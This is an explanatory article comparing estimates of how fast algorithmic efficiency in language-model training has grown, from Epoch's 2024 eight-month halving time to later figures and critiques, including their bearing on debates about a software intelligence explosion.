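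Gundlach and colleagues wrote in the original version of their paper that the 2024 paper's 22,000× gain was only 3.2 times their own total of 6,930×. But they treated 22,000× as the gain from 2012 to 2023, when it covers 2014 to 2023. Their own total is equivalent to 2.23× a year for 11 years. Halving the compute needed every eight months for 11 years would give a gain of about 93,000×, which is about 13 times their original total and 28 times their revised one. On a log scale, the experiments still account for most of the gain, but the two estimates agree less closely than the original comparison suggested.

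They also cite the 2024 paper for a 60× gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, and use that figure to support their own estimate of 91× for 2017. This looks like a mistake, because Ho's team estimated 7.2× in the preprint and 9.6× in the NeurIPS version, and 60× lies outside both intervals. Their paper does mention a 61× gain, but that result comes from Hernandez and Brown, who compared a 2017 transformer with Seq2Seq, a 2014 model, on English-to-French translation. That comparison uses a different task and includes three years of other improvements.

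### When the saving depends on scale

If one architecture's loss falls faster with compute than another's, no single number describes the saving. Suppose that the loss above the irreducible floor is a × C^(−p) for an LSTM and b × C^(−q) for a transformer, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. To match a transformer trained with C, an LSTM needs (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p) operations. Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

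gain = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

Because q/p is greater than 1, the gain grows with compute. If the exponents were equal, it would be the same at every scale.

When an algorithm saves more compute in larger training runs, its contribution is hard to separate from that of scaling. Suppose an architecture invented in 2017 cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 in that year's training runs and by a factor of 1,000 in the much larger runs of 2023. Measured algorithmic progress since 2017 would then be 100×, even if nobody had invented anything since. If training runs had stayed at their 2017 size, there would have been no measured progress.

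A trend fitted to publication dates can hide this effect, because newer models are usually also bigger. Ho's team had already written that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales, and that some innovations may stop helping as models grow. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and others still lacked the data to test whether savings depend on scale, and assumed that methods save the same fraction of compute at every scale.

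The measured growth in efficiency also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the design. Efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer, because they assign the ordinary transformer a constant 2× disadvantage.

Forethought, a research organisation, compares the projected efficiency gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 with a gain of 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The compute needed would then have halved about every 13 months, rather than about every seven with growing compute. Nearly all of the 155× comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, so the rate since that switch would be much slower. Gundlach's team gives a total of 20× at 10^18 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the 26× they had already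 measured at a smaller scale.

Other innovations may also depend on scale. Forethought cites one study that found a 7× gain from mixture-of-experts designs at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with compute, whereas Gundlach's team had assumed 2× at every scale. By contrast, a study of data filtering found that its benefit shrinks as compute grows, until it is better not to filter.

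### How far the experiments can be trusted

Ho discussed these experiments for Epoch AI in 2026 and found them suggestive but far from conclusive. The main objection is that the team extrapolated from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to savings at 10^23 FLOP. Savings could depend on scale differently for large models. According to Ho, Gundlach said that the project had little compute.

The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTMs, whose runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP. The fit starts at 10^16, so their curve is fitted to about one order of magnitude of compute and extended over six more. The revision shows how fragile such projections are, since the measured savings rose slightly while the projected saving from the early transformer in 2023 fell by half.

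The LSTMs may also have been set up less well than the transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. Switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. However, the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage with long texts. In earlier research, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech, but several other studies found that changing the architecture or optimiser has little effect on the scaling exponents.

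Ho also objects that the experiments leave out post-training and take the effect of better data from published estimates. The 2024 paper leaves out post-training too, but its halving time includes improvements in data, so the two totals do not measure quite the same thing. Gundlach's team took its 3× allowance for data from a comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The researchers who made that comparison claimed a 10× gain for their own dataset.

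Data may have mattered much more than that in recent years. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the effect of switching from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, with the effect of switching from a 2019 web dataset of about nine billion tokens to the much larger and better-filtered collections of 2025. On what the paper calls a naive interpretation, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. This is compatible with a large gain from the transformer, which was already in use by 2019. Ho also thinks that data quality and scale-dependence both played important roles. He notes in the Epoch AI article that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependence does.

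## How the figure was used and what later estimates give

The 2024 paper describes models published from 2012 to 2023 and doesn't forecast, but people began to draw forecasts from it at once. In the announcement from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), Ho called the result "crucial for understanding both historical and future progress". Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who had no part in the study, predicted that compute would account for most progress as long as compute budgets grew at least fourfold a year, but that algorithms could account for more if that growth slowed. Ho also said that the method doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, for which developers can tune a model, and this limitation has mattered more since.

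Ho and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at the main NeurIPS conference on 11 December 2024. A halving time of eight months means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, which later authors tend to round to 3. The rounding is harmless, but they often also leave out the estimate's interval of 2 to 22 months.

Forethought discusses a draft treaty against superintelligence that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The draft assumes the same 3× rate, with the compute needed for a given capability falling threefold each year. After five years, a run at the cap would match one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with the original methods, so the drafters also want to restrict algorithmic research. Forethought objects that if most past gains depended on growing compute, a cap would slow algorithmic progress too, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. It estimates a halving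 time of 13 months when compute is fixed at 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 25 in five years, instead of 243.

### Later estimates

Byrnes (2026) compares the 2024 figure with two similar-looking ones in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about 4× a year. He started from an older rate of 1.68× a year, equivalent to Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, and thought that progress had sped up since. *Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper led by Gundlach, gives about 3× a year, but for the cost of running models.

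Other estimates differ more from Epoch's 2024 figure. Gundlach's training experiments imply 2.23× a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about 6×. Aaron Scher, writing on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, estimated up to 60× a year for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. Epoch AI's list of estimates gives 16× as the median of Scher's results and 20× as Scher's overall guess, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Ho's own best guess by February 2026 was 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

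| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time (months) | Held fixed | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 8 | Perplexity | Published models, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach's experiments | 2.23× | 10.4 | Loss | Small training runs, extrapolated |
| *Price of Progress* | 3× | 7.6 | Benchmark score | Prices of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 6 | Performance in general | Informal judgement |
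| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 4.6 | Score combining 38 benchmarks | Training compute of leading models, without distilled ones |
| Scher, median | 16× | 3 | Capability level | Later models that caught up |
| Scher, upper figure | 60× | 2 | Capability level | Later models that caught up |
| Ho's guess, 2026 | 10× | 3.6 | Capability, counting all training | Judgement from several estimates |

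Much of the spread comes from replacing perplexity with benchmarks. For the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and others combined 1,324 results from 179 models into a single capability score, C, and assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of a model's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share a training recipe. This deals with part of Whitfill's objection, since better methods can't be confused with more compute where the methods are the same. The average k was 0.168 and Δb among leading models was 0.297, which gives e^1.77, or about 6×.

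Each Llama generation supplied only four models, and the result depends on which generation is used. The first Llama models give 5× a year, Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. A small k means extra compute does little for capability, so under the formula, more of the improvement must come from methods. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

Benchmark scores also reflect some improvements from post-training that perplexity doesn't capture. Epoch's list includes an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests. But developers can also train for the benchmarks themselves, which Ho thinks inflates the estimates slightly.

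Catch-up estimates are higher partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, not the compute used to train the teacher, so the saving looks very large. A developer can't use distillation to surpass the best existing model.

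Direct comparisons between a few models can also give badly wrong estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold reduction per month over a year gives a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. A less extreme example compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that used about as much training compute and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho derives a rate of 2× to 5× a year from their MMLU results.

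Ho's 10× a year is a judgement, and he has doubts about it. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models whose designs don't look that different. The rate from Gundlach's experiments is no more certain, because it depends on the period chosen. It is 2.23× a year for 2012 to 2023, but the projected gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 works out at about 3.5× a year.

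The price of using AI has fallen faster than the rates given by most of these estimates. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This cost can fall because chips get cheaper, competition cuts margins or a small distilled model replaces a large one. None of these requires a fall in the compute needed to train the best models, so the 13-fold figure shouldn't be compared directly with the 2024 one.

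### Byrnes's case against the agreement

According to Byrnes, the halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months describe three different things, so their agreement doesn't support any of them. He regards the 2024 figure as mostly an artefact of the scale-dependence that Gundlach's team reported. He estimates that better learning algorithms have brought a gain of less than 10× since 2018, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. This allows 3× for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 1.5× for five smaller changes and 2× for whatever Gundlach's team didn't test. The total gain is equivalent to roughly 30% a year, or a halving time of more than two and a half years.

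Amodei's figure of 4× a year would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, which Byrnes does not find credible. He suspects double counting. For example, if a company buys more chips, the difficulty of connecting them might lower the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, even though utilisation has only returned to its original level and the growth in compute already includes the new chips. Byrnes accepts the 3× figure in *Price of Progress* as a fact about running costs, and attributes most of it to distillation from ever better large models.

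Byrnes's test case is nanochat, a small open project that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later. That 600-fold fall in cost is a halving time of nine months, close to the 2024 paper's eight. Byrnes suggests that it could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering optimisations and 8× from better data. Without the hardware gains, the halving time is nearly 13 months, and without the data gains as well it is about 23. The split is Byrnes's guess, and he describes himself as far from an expert, but it shows how easily two halving times can agree without measuring the same thing.

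One commenter doubted that the 2024 method makes the mistake Byrnes describes, because the dataset includes many models from after 2018, of different sizes and dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. This would be a good answer if the dataset contained only transformers, but model 7 uses the same exponents for transformers and older architectures. If transformers gain more from size, the extra gain can appear in the fit as progress over time, because most of the large ones are recent.

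Another commenter listed more than a dozen innovations that Gundlach's experiments left out, including the optimiser Muon, which alone may give a 2× gain. One of the experimenters replied that their study and the 2024 paper both stop in 2023, before many of these appeared. The omissions therefore weaken Byrnes's low estimate for 2018 to 2026 more than they weaken his explanation of the eight-month figure.

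The same critic pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher had much better training data, including about 20 times as much text from books. Even if the data explains the result, it is a problem for any approach that infers the quality of a model's methods from its date.

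Byrnes also claims that better training data only slightly improves perplexity on a fixed text, so data can't explain much of the 2024 figure. This seems too strong, because in the example Ho's team gave, better training text lowered one model's WikiText perplexity by about a third, which is equivalent to nearly four years of algorithmic progress at their estimated rate.

### The debate about self-accelerating research

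The figure has mattered most in arguments about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement helps them find the next one faster, without more hardware. Ho and Whitfill (2025) write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree wildly about whether this would happen.

Many models of a software intelligence explosion depend on a ratio, r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is 1, doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency. In the simplest models, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Ho credits *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) with pointing out that existing estimates of r rely on efficiency growing 3× a year, a rate he now thinks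 is too low.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also take 3× from the 2024 paper. They assume that research inputs have grown threefold a year as well, so r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × 6.5 × u > 1

where u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method. The 6.5 is the number of points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e. With r = 1, u must exceed about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI after a rise of 16 points, which is about 9% per point, so the authors conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining.

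That conclusion depends on the 3×. The same formula with other estimates from the table above gives:

| Algorithmic progress per year | r | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23× | 0.73 | 21% |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| 6× | 1.63 | 9.4% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7.3% |

At Ho's 10×, the reported 9% would be enough, but this isn't a good reason to believe an explosion has begun. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research inputs have probably grown faster than 3× a year recently, which would lower r. But the 2024 paper's interval of 2 to 22 months allows r to range from about 0.3 to 3.8, so it can't settle the question.

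The paper is also cited for the idea that most algorithmic progress saves data, which would mean that a shortage of data needn't hold AI back. That idea rests on the least reliable part of the fit. Ho calls it "pretty weak evidence", because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gains from data to parameters.

### Would progress stall without more compute?

Even a correct historical rate might not apply to a future in which compute stops growing. The usual assumption is that capability depends on A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so doubling A helps equally at any scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case:

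C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, and better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers could invent excellent algorithms but have too little compute to benefit from them.

The authors write that Gundlach's experiments "conclusively" show the usual assumption to be wrong, which is a strong conclusion to draw from such small training runs. They also give a reason the stall might not happen. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best in large runs because they expected their runs to grow. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work better in small runs, as academic groups already do.

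Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependence makes an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. His argument is about how AI companies probably measure progress internally. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company records a gain of about 3×. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×.

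The correction is modest because the comparison spans only one year. Both sets of methods already include the transformer, so its growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't affect the result. The 2024 paper covers a decade in which the field changed architectures, so Davidson's reassurance doesn't apply to it. He wants companies to publish measurements that would show how large the correction is in practice.

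According to Forethought, slower past progress at fixed compute suggests slower future progress, but the past is a poor guide if larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm discoverable. In that case, many more improvements might be available to an intelligence explosion that began with runs of 10^32 FLOP than to one that began at 10^27. Ho thinks compute bottlenecks make an explosion less likely than he used to believe, but don't rule it out. Progress through better data might be less constrained, for instance if AI systems could build better training environments for one another.

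### Algorithms and compute since 2023

The 2024 paper attributed most of the improvement up to 2023 to scaling. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 work on scaling laws. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Outside researchers who overestimate the compute of recent models will underestimate their efficiency.

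The two findings can both be true. Kaplan is describing later years and capabilities that include post-training, while Ho's team measured how well pre-trained models predict text. The share of progress that comes from algorithms also depends on how fast compute grows, as Finnveden had noted. Cunningham and colleagues cite long-run growth in training compute of 4× to 5× a year. At those rates, algorithmic progress of 3× a year accounts for 41–44% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale, and progress of 10× a year accounts for 59–62%.

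Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Companies therefore used compute to achieve some of what counts as algorithmic progress.

Kaplan was replying to his counterpart at OpenAI, Pachocki (2026), who published the company's pre-training losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use such figures to set shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as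 fast. Ho's team used the same kind of measure, but a faster fall in loss could come from larger training runs as well as better methods. Calculating a halving time from these losses would require the training compute of each of the 13 models.
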